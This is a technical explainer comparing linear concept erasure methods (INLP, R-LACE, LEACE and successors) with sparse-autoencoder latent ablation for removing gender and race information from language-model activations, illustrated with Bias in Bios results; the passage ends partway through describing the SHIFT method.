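# Removing gender and race information from language models: sparse dictionary latents compared with linear concept erasure and probes

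## What it means to remove gender or race from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation, and the next layer takes that list as input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. Among other things, activations carry information about people, such as that a biography describes a woman or that the name on a loan application is more common among Black Americans. This information can bias what the model writes, as well as any classifier trained on the activations, such as one that guesses a person's profession from an online biography.

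One remedy is to edit the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Older methods use labelled examples to find a direction that separates, for instance, texts about women from texts about men, and remove that direction. Newer methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks each activation into many small parts, and switch off the parts related to gender or race. Whether the newer methods do better depends a good deal on what "remove" means.

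### Probes and directions

An activation is a vector $x$. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers often average the activations over its tokens. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) does this with biographies, using the next-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model. A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that can be trained on such vectors. It computes $w \cdot x + c$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ are learned, and predicts "woman" if the result is positive and "man" otherwise. If a probe does well on texts outside its training data, the activations contain gender information that a single weighted sum can extract. In that sense gender lies along a direction, because the probe's score depends only on the component of $x$ along $w$.

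There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the women's biographies, average those of the men's, and subtract. Scale this difference-in-means direction to length one and call it $u$. Removing it is a projection:

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a constant guess at an attribute does as well as any linear classifier if and only if all the groups have the same mean activation, or, equivalently, no coordinate of the activation covaries with the label. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score on a group equals its score at the group's mean, and, with a convex loss, its average loss on the group is at least its loss at that mean. If the groups share a mean, giving everyone the score at that mean therefore does at least as well as using the classifier.

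Projecting out $u$ makes the two means equal, so it achieves linear concept erasure on the data used to compute the means. INLP removes a series of probe directions one at a time, LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalises the means, and affine concept editing (ACE) moves the component along a concept direction to a chosen neutral value instead of to zero. Once fitted, each of these methods applies the same formula to every input. None of them is guaranteed to stop a nonlinear classifier from recovering the concept, since two groups can have the same mean and still differ in, for example, their spread around it.

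### Sparse autoencoders and two ways to delete a latent

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks and colleagues:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each entry $i$ of the dictionary is a latent, with a fixed direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input; $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design, which computes the strengths by applying a linear map and then setting negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, $\lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$. The penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero on any given input. Training requires only ordinary, unlabelled text.

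Sparse dictionary latents are appealing because people can often tell what a latent is about from the texts on which it fires. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found one that fires on female-related words in women's biographies and makes the words "husband" and "née" more likely to follow. Another fires on "RN" and "nurse". Someone who wants a profession classifier without gender bias can delete the first latent and keep the second.

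Deleting a set $S$ of latents (latent ablation) means setting their strengths to zero, and there are two ways to carry this out. One subtracts their contribution from the original activation:

$$x_{\text{keep}} = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,v_i$$

The other replaces the activation by the SAE's reconstruction, minus the deleted latents:

$$x_{\text{drop}} = \sum_{i \notin S} f_i(x)\,v_i + b$$

The two results differ by exactly $\epsilon(x)$, which is large enough to matter. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, this error accounts for 1–15% of the activation's variance. Replacing activations with their reconstructions, without deleting any latents, raises Pythia-70M's next-token loss by 0.24 to 0.58 in the residual stream (the running activation that each layer adds to), but by only 0.01 to 0.05 for the outputs of attention layers.

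When a method discards the SAE's reconstruction error and the model loses some ability, the cause may be the missing error rather than the deleted latents. Discarding the error also removes any gender information it contained, and that removal may be wrongly attributed to deleting the latents. If the method keeps the error, any gender information the SAE failed to capture stays in the activation.

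*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) adds the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction error back so that only the targeted latents change. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead attaches its classifiers directly to the SAE's output.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) argues that, for a well-trained SAE, setting a latent to zero is equivalent to setting it to an average value, because a latent is off on most inputs. Setting a whole activation to zero, by contrast, would put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The argument is reasonable for text in general but seems a little weaker for activations averaged over a biography, since nearly all biographies contain a gendered pronoun somewhere.

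### The two families on four biographies

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first representing gender and the second profession. In this invented example, the SAE has one gender latent, with direction (1, 0), which fires on "she" but fails to fire on "husband".

| Biography | Original | After projection | After latent ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, many uses of "she" | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
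| Woman, only cue is "husband" | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Man | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Man | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 3) |

The women's mean is (3, 2) and the men's is (−1, 2), so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0). Projecting out this direction changes all four activations, including the men's, and moves both means to (0, 2). Latent ablation changes only one activation, which moves the women's mean to (1, 2) and halves the gap between the means.

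A probe trained before the ablation, with its cut-off at 1 on the first number, misclassifies the first woman as a man afterwards. But a new probe trained after the ablation, with its cut-off at −0.5, can classify all four people correctly.

Real dictionaries do miss cases in this way. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) describes how the sparsity penalty produces "feature absorption". A latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the right tokens but miss an arbitrary 5% because a more specific latent fires on those instead. Zeroing latents removes a concept completely only if they include every latent that represents it.

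*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that steering a model along a race direction (adding a multiple of that direction to its activations) changed its credit decisions. However, the paper found no race-related latents when it searched for ones whose strength differed between applications with Black and White names, controlling for credit score, income, loan amount and other variables. Race may be spread thinly over many latents, though the paper also raises the possibility that the search failed because of the dictionaries used, which had some 16,000 latents each.

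Selectivity also has an advantage, because error-keeping ablation leaves a text's activations unchanged if the latent doesn't fire on it. Projection changes any activations with a component along $u$, whatever caused that component. If words about nursing also push activations along $u$, projection also removes that part of the profession signal.

### Bias in Bios

Several of the main gender experiments use data from *Bias in Bios*, for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406). They took the profession label from the opening sentence and gave the classifier only the rest. In their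 example, the classifier's text about "Nancy Lee", a registered nurse, starts at "She graduated from Lehigh University".

The gender label comes from pronouns. The biographies are usually in the third person but often written by their subjects, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the pronoun as a likely self-identification. They also note that a binary label erases people who do not fit it. The dataset has no race label, so work on race has to use other material, mostly names in prompts.

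De-Arteaga and colleagues measured bias by comparing how often a classifier recognised the women and the men in each profession. For example, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier that used only which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. Using it for recruiting would worsen the existing imbalance.

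Deleting first names and words like "she" and "Mr" from the biographies narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but did not close them. On data balanced by gender and profession, new classifiers still guessed gender correctly from the scrubbed biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, partly from words such as "husband" and "mother". So many words correlate with gender that deleting them all is not feasible, which is a reasonable motive for editing activations instead.

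*Bias in Bios* suits erasure research because each text has two labels, one to preserve and one to remove, and experimenters can make them correlate as strongly as they like. In LabHC's slightly smaller copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, 53.9% of the subjects are men, 29.8% are professors and 4.78% are nurses. Marks and colleagues drew two subsets from the original. Their ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, while their balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that detects gender and ignores profession can score perfectly on the ambiguous set, but it would get only half of the balanced set right.

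### Which labels each family needs

Linear methods need a gender label for every training text. They also need a training set in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated. In the ambiguous set, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. An eraser fitted on this set equalises the mean activations for men and women, which are also the means for professors and nurses, so it deletes the profession signal along with gender.

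Whether removing a concept with an SAE requires labels for that concept depends on how the latents are chosen. In SHIFT, a procedure from Marks and colleagues, a person reads the latents that most affect a biased classifier and deletes those that look irrelevant to the task. This requires profession labels and a lot of reading, but no data that separate gender from profession. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) replaced the human reader with a language model. They also tried a shortcut that ranks latents by their effect on a probe trained to predict gender, which requires gender labels just as a linear eraser does.

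Shan and Mueller compared two other rules for picking latents. One ranks latents by how strongly they correlate with a demographic category, taken from the prompt or the model's own answer. The other ranks them by how much they affect the probability of the model's answer, and requires no external demographic label.

This advantage matters less for biographies, because gender labels are easy to get from pronouns and the experimenter needs some labels anyway to check whether the edit worked. It matters much more for a signal that nobody thought to label, which is the situation Marks and colleagues had in mind.

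### Four goals that go by one name

A paper that claims to have removed gender may be claiming any of four things.

Removing gender or race may mean that nobody can read the attribute from the edited activations. The test is to train a new probe after the edit, and the ablated biographies in the table fail it. Belrose and colleagues argue that if no classifier of a given kind can predict the attribute, the model cannot use it either, provided that kind of classifier is expressive enough compared with the model. The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use the attribute even if no linear classifier can predict it at the edited layer.

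A more modest goal is to stop one particular classifier from using the attribute. The experimenter trains a classifier on biased data, edits its input and tests it on balanced data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test as one in which the classifier is not retrained between the edit and the test. Gender may remain perfectly readable to another probe.

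A probe may make little use of gender even before gender is removed. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained probes only on male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, the Pythia-70M probe's predictions matched gender 77% of the time and profession 72%. The Gemma-2-2B probe's predictions matched gender 64% of the time and profession 86%. The Gemma probe had mostly learned profession, so the researchers had to delete profession latents, rather than gender latents, to change its accuracy by a large amount.

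A model that answers questions or screens applicants should be judged by whether its own decisions depend on the attribute. One test is to change the name on an application and see whether the model's decision changes. In another, Shan and Mueller asked Gemma models to assign a gender or a race to each of 41 professions, and measured how far the answers were from an even split. A probe's accuracy is at best indirect evidence of how a model will do on either test.

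Finally, the edited model should still be able to classify professions, predict text and answer unrelated questions. Shan and Mueller also want it to recognize demographics. They want a model that no longer associates nursing with women but can still tell that a given name usually belongs to a woman. An edit that made gender unreadable everywhere would not meet that standard.

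## Erasing gender from biography embeddings with INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

The INLP, R-LACE and LEACE papers all test their methods by removing gender from BERT's representations of biographies. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reads a whole text at once instead of continuing it word by word. People often use it to turn a text into a single vector, or embedding. This is usually the last layer's activation at a special marker that BERT places before the first word. In the common base version of BERT, the vector has 768 numbers.

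A linear classifier can use the biography embeddings to pick the right profession out of the 28 in *Bias in Bios* about 80% of the time, and a linear probe can use them to tell women from men 99% of the time. Erasure is meant to make the gender probe fail while the profession classifier keeps working.

The experiments also measure whether the classifier treats women and men in the same profession alike. The true-positive rate for female surgeons is the share of them that the classifier recognises as surgeons. With De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-count classifier, the gap between the men's rate and the women's was 0.165. To get one number for all professions, researchers take the root mean square of the 28 gaps:

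$$G=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y}\left(\text{TPR}_{\text{women},y}-\text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}\right)^2}$$

### INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe with weights $w$ to predict gender from the current vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along $w$, so that $x$ becomes $x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$. The probe now gives every text the same score.
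3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and repeat, until no new probe does better than always guessing the larger group.

Each round of INLP removes one dimension. The repetition is necessary because a new probe can usually find another direction that predicts gender. In tests on GloVe, an older set of embeddings with one fixed vector per word, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 54.4% accuracy after ten rounds of INLP. After the removal of ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", its accuracy was still 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, most of which people would not think to pick.

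INLP ran for 300 rounds on BERT's biography embeddings. A probe may fail to detect gender across a whole dataset but still detect it among nurses, so each round trained the probe only on people from one randomly chosen profession. The classifier's last layer was then retrained on the projected vectors. Profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470.

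INLP reduced the same correlation more than deleting words did. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the biographies, the correlation was still 0.71 for a classifier built on word vectors. With INLP on word vectors it was 0.425, although the pronouns were still in the text.

The same paper also tests INLP on race, using dialect as a proxy. The classifier has to decide whether tweets in African American English and Standard American English are happy or sad. When race and sentiment were unrelated, INLP barely changed accuracy (from 0.76 to 0.75) and reduced the gap only from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, INLP cut the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some of that lost accuracy had probably depended on using race as a clue to sentiment. But 0.67 is well below the 0.75 of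 the balanced case, so INLP seems to have removed a good deal of real sentiment information as well.

### R-LACE

INLP removes whichever direction suits the current probe best, which need not be the direction whose loss would hurt all probes most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the latter. They set up a game between a probe with weights $w$ and an opponent who chooses a projection $P$:

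$$\min_{w}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_n \ell\left(z_n,\ w\cdot P x_n\right)$$

Here $z_n$ is the gender label of text $n$, $\ell$ is the probe's loss, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that delete $k$ dimensions. The probe is trained to minimize the loss and the opponent to maximize it.

The game is awkward to solve because the average of two projections is generally not a projection, so small steps lead out of the permitted set. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) enlarges the set to include all such averages, which are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves the probe and one that changes $P$ to increase the probe's loss, after which it moves $P$ back to the nearest matrix in the enlarged set.

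On BERT's biography embeddings, first compressed to 300 dimensions, deleting one dimension with R-LACE lowered a gender probe's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the larger group. One round of INLP left the probe at 99.0%, and 100 rounds, which deleted 100 dimensions, lowered it to 53.2%. Those 100 rounds also lowered profession accuracy from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after R-LACE. The gap fell from 0.145 to 0.099 with INLP and to 0.109 with R-LACE.

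This result undercuts the earlier inference from INLP. Many directions predict gender, but deleting one well-chosen direction is enough to defeat every linear probe.

### The zero-covariance theorem

*LEACE* proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if women and men have the same mean embedding, or equivalently, if no coordinate covaries with gender. This is why erasing one direction is enough, and it also determines which direction that must be.

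Equal means and zero covariance are equivalent. Let $Z$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let $X_i$ be the $i$-th coordinate of the embedding $X$, and let $p$ be the share of women. Then $\text{Cov}(X_i,Z)=p\,(E[X_i\mid Z=1]-E[X_i])$. This is zero exactly when the women's mean equals the overall mean, and therefore also the men's mean.

To see that equal means are necessary to defeat every probe, and not only sufficient, take a probe with the usual logistic loss, set its weights to zero and let it guess $p$ for everyone. The gradient of its expected loss with respect to the weights is

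$$E[(p-Z)\,X]=-\text{Cov}(X,Z)$$

If the covariance is not zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best available.

The theorem applies to the convex losses that people use to train probes, but not to accuracy. Suppose the women's values on some axis are −3, 1, 1 and 1, and the men's are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both means are zero, but a cut-off at zero classifies 75% of these people correctly. A probe trained with a convex loss would not get a lower loss from that cut-off than from a constant guess.

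Consider an edit of the form $r(x)=Px+b$, where $P$ can be any matrix. The covariance with $Z$ after the edit is $P\,\text{Cov}(X,Z)$, so the edit erases gender if and only if $P$ sends the vector $\text{Cov}(X,Z)$ to zero. With two groups, this vector points along the difference in means, $\delta$, so $\delta$ is the only direction the edit must remove.

R-LACE's search therefore has a known answer. If an orthogonal projection removes one dimension and erases gender perfectly, the removed direction must be the difference between the mean embeddings of the two genders, which can be computed from two averages without training. Ravfogel and colleagues derived the same direction in closed form for squared loss.

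Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection of word vectors along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations, so its extra rounds can sometimes help.

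### LEACE's formula

The theorem determines which direction an edit must delete, but leaves open where the edited vectors end up. LEACE uses this freedom to change the vectors as little as possible. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $X$ and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. The formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu),\qquad W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$$

The sign $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. Multiplying by $W$ whitens the data, meaning it rescales and rotates them so that all directions have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto the whitened covariance vector $W\,\text{Cov}(X,Z)$, which picks out the part linked to gender. Multiplying by $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$.

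With two groups and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The vector $w$ gives the weights of the best least-squares probe. LEACE uses this probe to estimate how gendered an embedding is, then corrects the embedding along the difference in means. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps, and the simple projection uses the difference in means for both.

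Among all edits of the form $r(x)=Px+b$ that leave zero covariance with gender, LEACE's has the lowest mean squared distance from the original embedding, $E\lVert r(X)-X\rVert^2$. The same formula minimizes mean squared distance under any measure that comes from an inner product, including those that stretch or tilt some axes.

Erasing gender doesn't require the edited points to lie in the subspace at right angles to $\delta$. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in that subspace, but another subspace may be closer to the data on average.

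LEACE minimizes the size of its edit without taking profession into account, so even a small edit can remove information the profession classifier needs. The edit is also the smallest only among those that do not use a person's own gender label at run time. If the labels are available, a smaller edit is to subtract from each embedding the difference between its gender group's mean and the overall mean.

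### A worked example with two numbers

Take two equally large groups with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the covariance matrix of all the data be

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The difference in means points along (1, 0), so a linear probe can't use the second number alone. But the second number correlates with the first, so using both helps the probe cancel noise in the first. The best probe has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(1,0)$, that is, to (2, −1).

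Putting $w=(2,-1)$ and $\delta=(1,0)$ into LEACE's formula gives a correction of $(2x_1-x_2)/2=x_1-x_2/2$ along the first axis, so the vector $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes $(x_2/2,\ x_2)$. LEACE replaces the first number with its best linear estimate from the second. The mean squared change is $E[(x_1-x_2/2)^2]=2-1+0.5=1.5$.

| Edit | $(x_1,x_2)$ becomes | Group means afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
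| LEACE | $(x_2/2,\ x_2)$ | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Projection along the difference in means | $(0,\ x_2)$ | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 2 |
| INLP, one round | $\frac{x_1+2x_2}{5}\,(1,\ 2)$ | (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 4 |

The first round of INLP deletes the component along (2, −1). This edit is smaller than LEACE's, but the group means still differ, so another probe can do better than chance. All the data now lie on the line through (1, 2), so the second probe must point along that line, and deleting its direction leaves no information in the data. INLP works the same way on BERT's embeddings, which have far more dimensions. Each round removes the direction that best predicts gender but leaves part of the difference in means.

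If gender labels were available at run time, one could subtract (1, 0) from the first group and add it to the second. The mean squared change would be only 1.

### When the smaller edit makes a difference

In this example, LEACE and the simple projection both preserve only $x_2$. LEACE's output has two nonzero numbers, but one is half the other, so a new classifier could learn the same things from either output.

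Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) that this holds in general. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear or logistic regression fitted afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions with either one, provided that its loss has a unique minimum. Someone who fits a new profession classifier to the edited embeddings without a penalty therefore gains nothing from using LEACE instead of projecting out the difference between two averages.

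The size of the edit matters when the later parts of the system stay unchanged, as they normally do in a language model. Belrose and colleagues tested this in *LEACE* by removing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of several models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal projection that matches the difference-in-means projection when there are only two groups. In LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random directions left the loss unchanged to two decimal places.

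Even a small edit can stop a model from working. Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised Pythia-6.9B's loss from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their overall frequency. Gender is surely less central to writing a sentence than parts of speech are, so I expect removing it to do much less damage, but this experiment did not include gender.

Holsteg and colleagues' method, SPLICE, makes the smallest edit that removes the embeddings' covariance with gender while leaving their covariance with profession exactly unchanged. They report that it outperforms the earlier methods on *Bias in Bios* when they refit the classifier with regularisation. SPLICE cannot work on the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, because the two covariances point in the same direction there and no edit can both delete and preserve that direction.

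### Why a gap remains after gender becomes unreadable

The table shows results on BERT's biography embeddings from the papers that introduced the three methods. The starting gaps range from 0.145 to 0.198 even though the papers nominally use the same data and model, so comparing rows within a year is safer than comparing them across years.

| Year | Edit | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy, linear probe | Profession accuracy | Gap |
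|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 0 | – | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| 2020 | INLP | 300 | – | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| 2022 | None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| 2022 | INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| 2022 | INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| 2022 | R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| 2022 | R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |
| 2023 | None | 0 | – | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| 2023 | LEACE | 1 | chance | 77.3% | 0.084 |
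| 2023 | LEACE, classifier refitted | 1 | chance | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Belrose and colleagues also plotted gender-prediction accuracy against the mean squared size of the edit. Only LEACE reduced accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was about a hundred times faster because it uses a formula instead of training.

The last two rows of the table matter most for anyone who wants a fairer classifier. LEACE cut the gap by more than half, but when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, most of the gap came back, leaving a net reduction of about 20%. R-LACE with one dimension, also with a refitted classifier, reduced the gap by about 25%. Given Holsteg and colleagues' theorem, we would expect similar results, because both methods delete essentially the same direction.

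A gap survives when no linear probe can detect gender because erasure equalises the mean embeddings of all women and all men, while the gap compares women and men within a profession. Equalising the overall means can even conflict with closing the gap within a profession.

Suppose a classifier's "nurse" score averaged 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender, and that 10% of the women and 1% of the men were nurses. The average score would be 0.10 for women and 0.01 for men. Linear erasure makes these averages equal, which it can only do by giving women lower scores than men in the same profession or by making the score useless for finding nurses.

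With the old classifier, that shift presumably offsets the existing bias, but a refitted classifier can find new weights that again suit the majority gender in each profession. INLP's refinement of training probes within one profession at a time addresses this problem, which may partly explain why it halved the gap even with a retrained classifier. It used 300 dimensions and lost almost six points of accuracy.

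Ravfogel and colleagues found an even starker case in 2022 with versions of BERT fine-tuned (trained further) to recognise professions. R-LACE lowered gender accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117, which is within the variation between runs. They concluded that the link between reading gender and treating people unequally is not clear-cut. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network tries to read gender while BERT learns both to recognise professions and to stop it. The second network ended up near chance, but new probes could still read gender more than 99% of the time.

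### Nonlinear probes still find gender

The main objection to all three methods is that they leave gender information in the embeddings that a nonlinear classifier can recover. If women's values on some axis are −2 and 2 and men's are −1 and 1, the means are equal and a linear probe fitted to those values does no better than guessing. A classifier that uses the absolute value identifies everyone's gender correctly.

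Real embeddings contain a lot of nonlinear gender information. On GloVe vectors, INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. After R-LACE, a similar network scored above 90%, as did a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which classifies a word by its distance from known examples. The same kind of support vector machine did no better than chance after 35 rounds of INLP, so INLP's heavier edit seems to have removed some of the nonlinear signal too.

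How serious this is depends on what processes the edited vectors. The INLP and R-LACE papers both advise passing them only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. That advice is reasonable for a linear profession classifier on top of BERT, but it doesn't help with an edit in the middle of a language model, where every later layer is nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier without severely damaging the embeddings, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a vector could contain gender in encrypted form.

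Others have tried anyway. *Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps INLP's loop but replaces the linear probe with a neural network. If $f(x)$ is the network's score, positive for one gender and negative for the other, each step moves an embedding to where a local linear approximation of the network would be undecided:

$$x\ \to\ x-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

For a linear probe without a constant term, this is exactly INLP's projection. With a neural network probe, the direction differs from one embedding to the next, so the procedure doesn't remove a dimension from the embedding space in each round.

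Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, went back to a single orthogonal projection and changed what it has to achieve. Equal means are no longer enough. The whole distribution of edited embeddings should be the same for women and men. They measure the difference between two distributions by comparing similarities:

$$D=E[k(a,a')]+E[k(b,b')]-2\,E[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the edited embeddings of two random women, $b$ and $b'$ are those of two random men, and $k$ is a similarity that decays with distance. The method, called LEOPARD, uses a Gaussian similarity, for which $D$ is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It searches for the projection with the lowest $D$ among those that keep a chosen number of dimensions. It works better if LEACE removes the linear signal first.

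They compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train neural networks to erase information. All the probes in this comparison are nonlinear. Always guessing the most common answer would score 53.5% on gender and 33.5% on profession.

| Edit to BERT's embeddings | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
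| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Near-complete protection against these probes lowered profession accuracy by 14 to 29 points, while R-LACE's protection against linear probes lowered it by 0.3 points. At a milder setting, which kept 350 dimensions, the profession classifier scored 72.7% and the gap fell from 0.156 to 0.104.

Completely erasing gender unavoidably removes some information about profession, because the two are correlated in this dataset. For example, a nurse is probably a woman, so any embedding that reveals the profession also reveals something about gender.

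Saillenfest and Lemberger also found similar results for race, using a version of the two-dialect tweets in which race and sentiment are balanced. FaRM and KRaM reduced race accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy only fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD did worse on both measures, leaving race accuracy higher, at 57.2%, and sentiment accuracy lower, at 70.2%.

### A more recent nonlinear eraser

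Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, claim a much better trade-off between removing gender and preserving other information. They train an encoder that turns an embedding into a new vector, and a decoder that rebuilds the original embedding from that vector and the person's gender label. Because the decoder receives the label, the new vector doesn't need to encode gender, and training penalizes any statistical dependence between the two. The training uses no profession labels. At run time, one can use the encoder's output as the erased embedding, or give the decoder the other gender label to produce an embedding with the gender switched.

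They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the new vector is fully independent of gender, then the new vector retains everything in the embedding apart from gender. They assume that everything else is independent of gender, which is false for biographies because the share of women differs between professions. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealised, and in a simulation they found that small violations did only a little harm. The proof also doesn't show that training will achieve perfect rebuilding and full independence, so the evidence for the method has to come from probes.

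Simai and colleagues report that, on BERT embeddings of biographies, their method gives higher profession accuracy at a given level of gender leakage than all the methods they compared it with. These include Obliviator, a recent nonlinear eraser, even in a version that uses profession labels. They also claim a better trade-off on several other datasets, sensitive attributes and language models.

In all these biography experiments, the model only supplies embeddings for a separate classifier. Researchers have applied affine concept editing to the race and gender directions of large models that make decisions themselves, such as whom to interview for a job.

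## Deleting gender latents by hand from a biased profession classifier

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE need labelled texts that include exceptions to the link between gender and profession, such as male nurses. Sometimes such data is unavailable. All the examples of one class may come from one source and all those of the other class from another, so that a classifier learns to recognise the source. The developer may also not suspect that the classifier uses gender.

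Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) for these cases. It has four steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's output on its own training data.
2. Have a person read each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Delete the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the deletions in place.

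They tested SHIFT on the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses.

### The biased probe

The classifier is a linear probe on activations from the next-to-last of Pythia-70M's six layers, averaged over the tokens of each biography. Marks and colleagues trained it by logistic regression in one pass over the ambiguous set. They chose the layer by the probe's accuracy on held-out biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the balanced set did not influence the design.

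On the balanced set, the probe predicts the right profession 61.9% of the time. If we read "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", the same predictions match the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The probe's worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest profession accuracy among the four gender-by-profession groups, is 24.4%.

Some arithmetic shows where the errors are. For male professors and female nurses, a right answer about profession is also a right answer about gender. For male nurses and female professors, exactly one of the two can be right. Let $A$ be the average profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $B$ the average on male nurses and female professors. With four equally large groups, profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ are

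$$P=\frac{A+B}{2},\qquad G=\frac{A+(1-B)}{2}$$

so $A=P+G-\tfrac12$ and $B=P-G+\tfrac12$. For the original probe, $A$ is 99.3% and $B$ is 24.5%. It gets almost every male professor and female nurse right, and about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors wrong.

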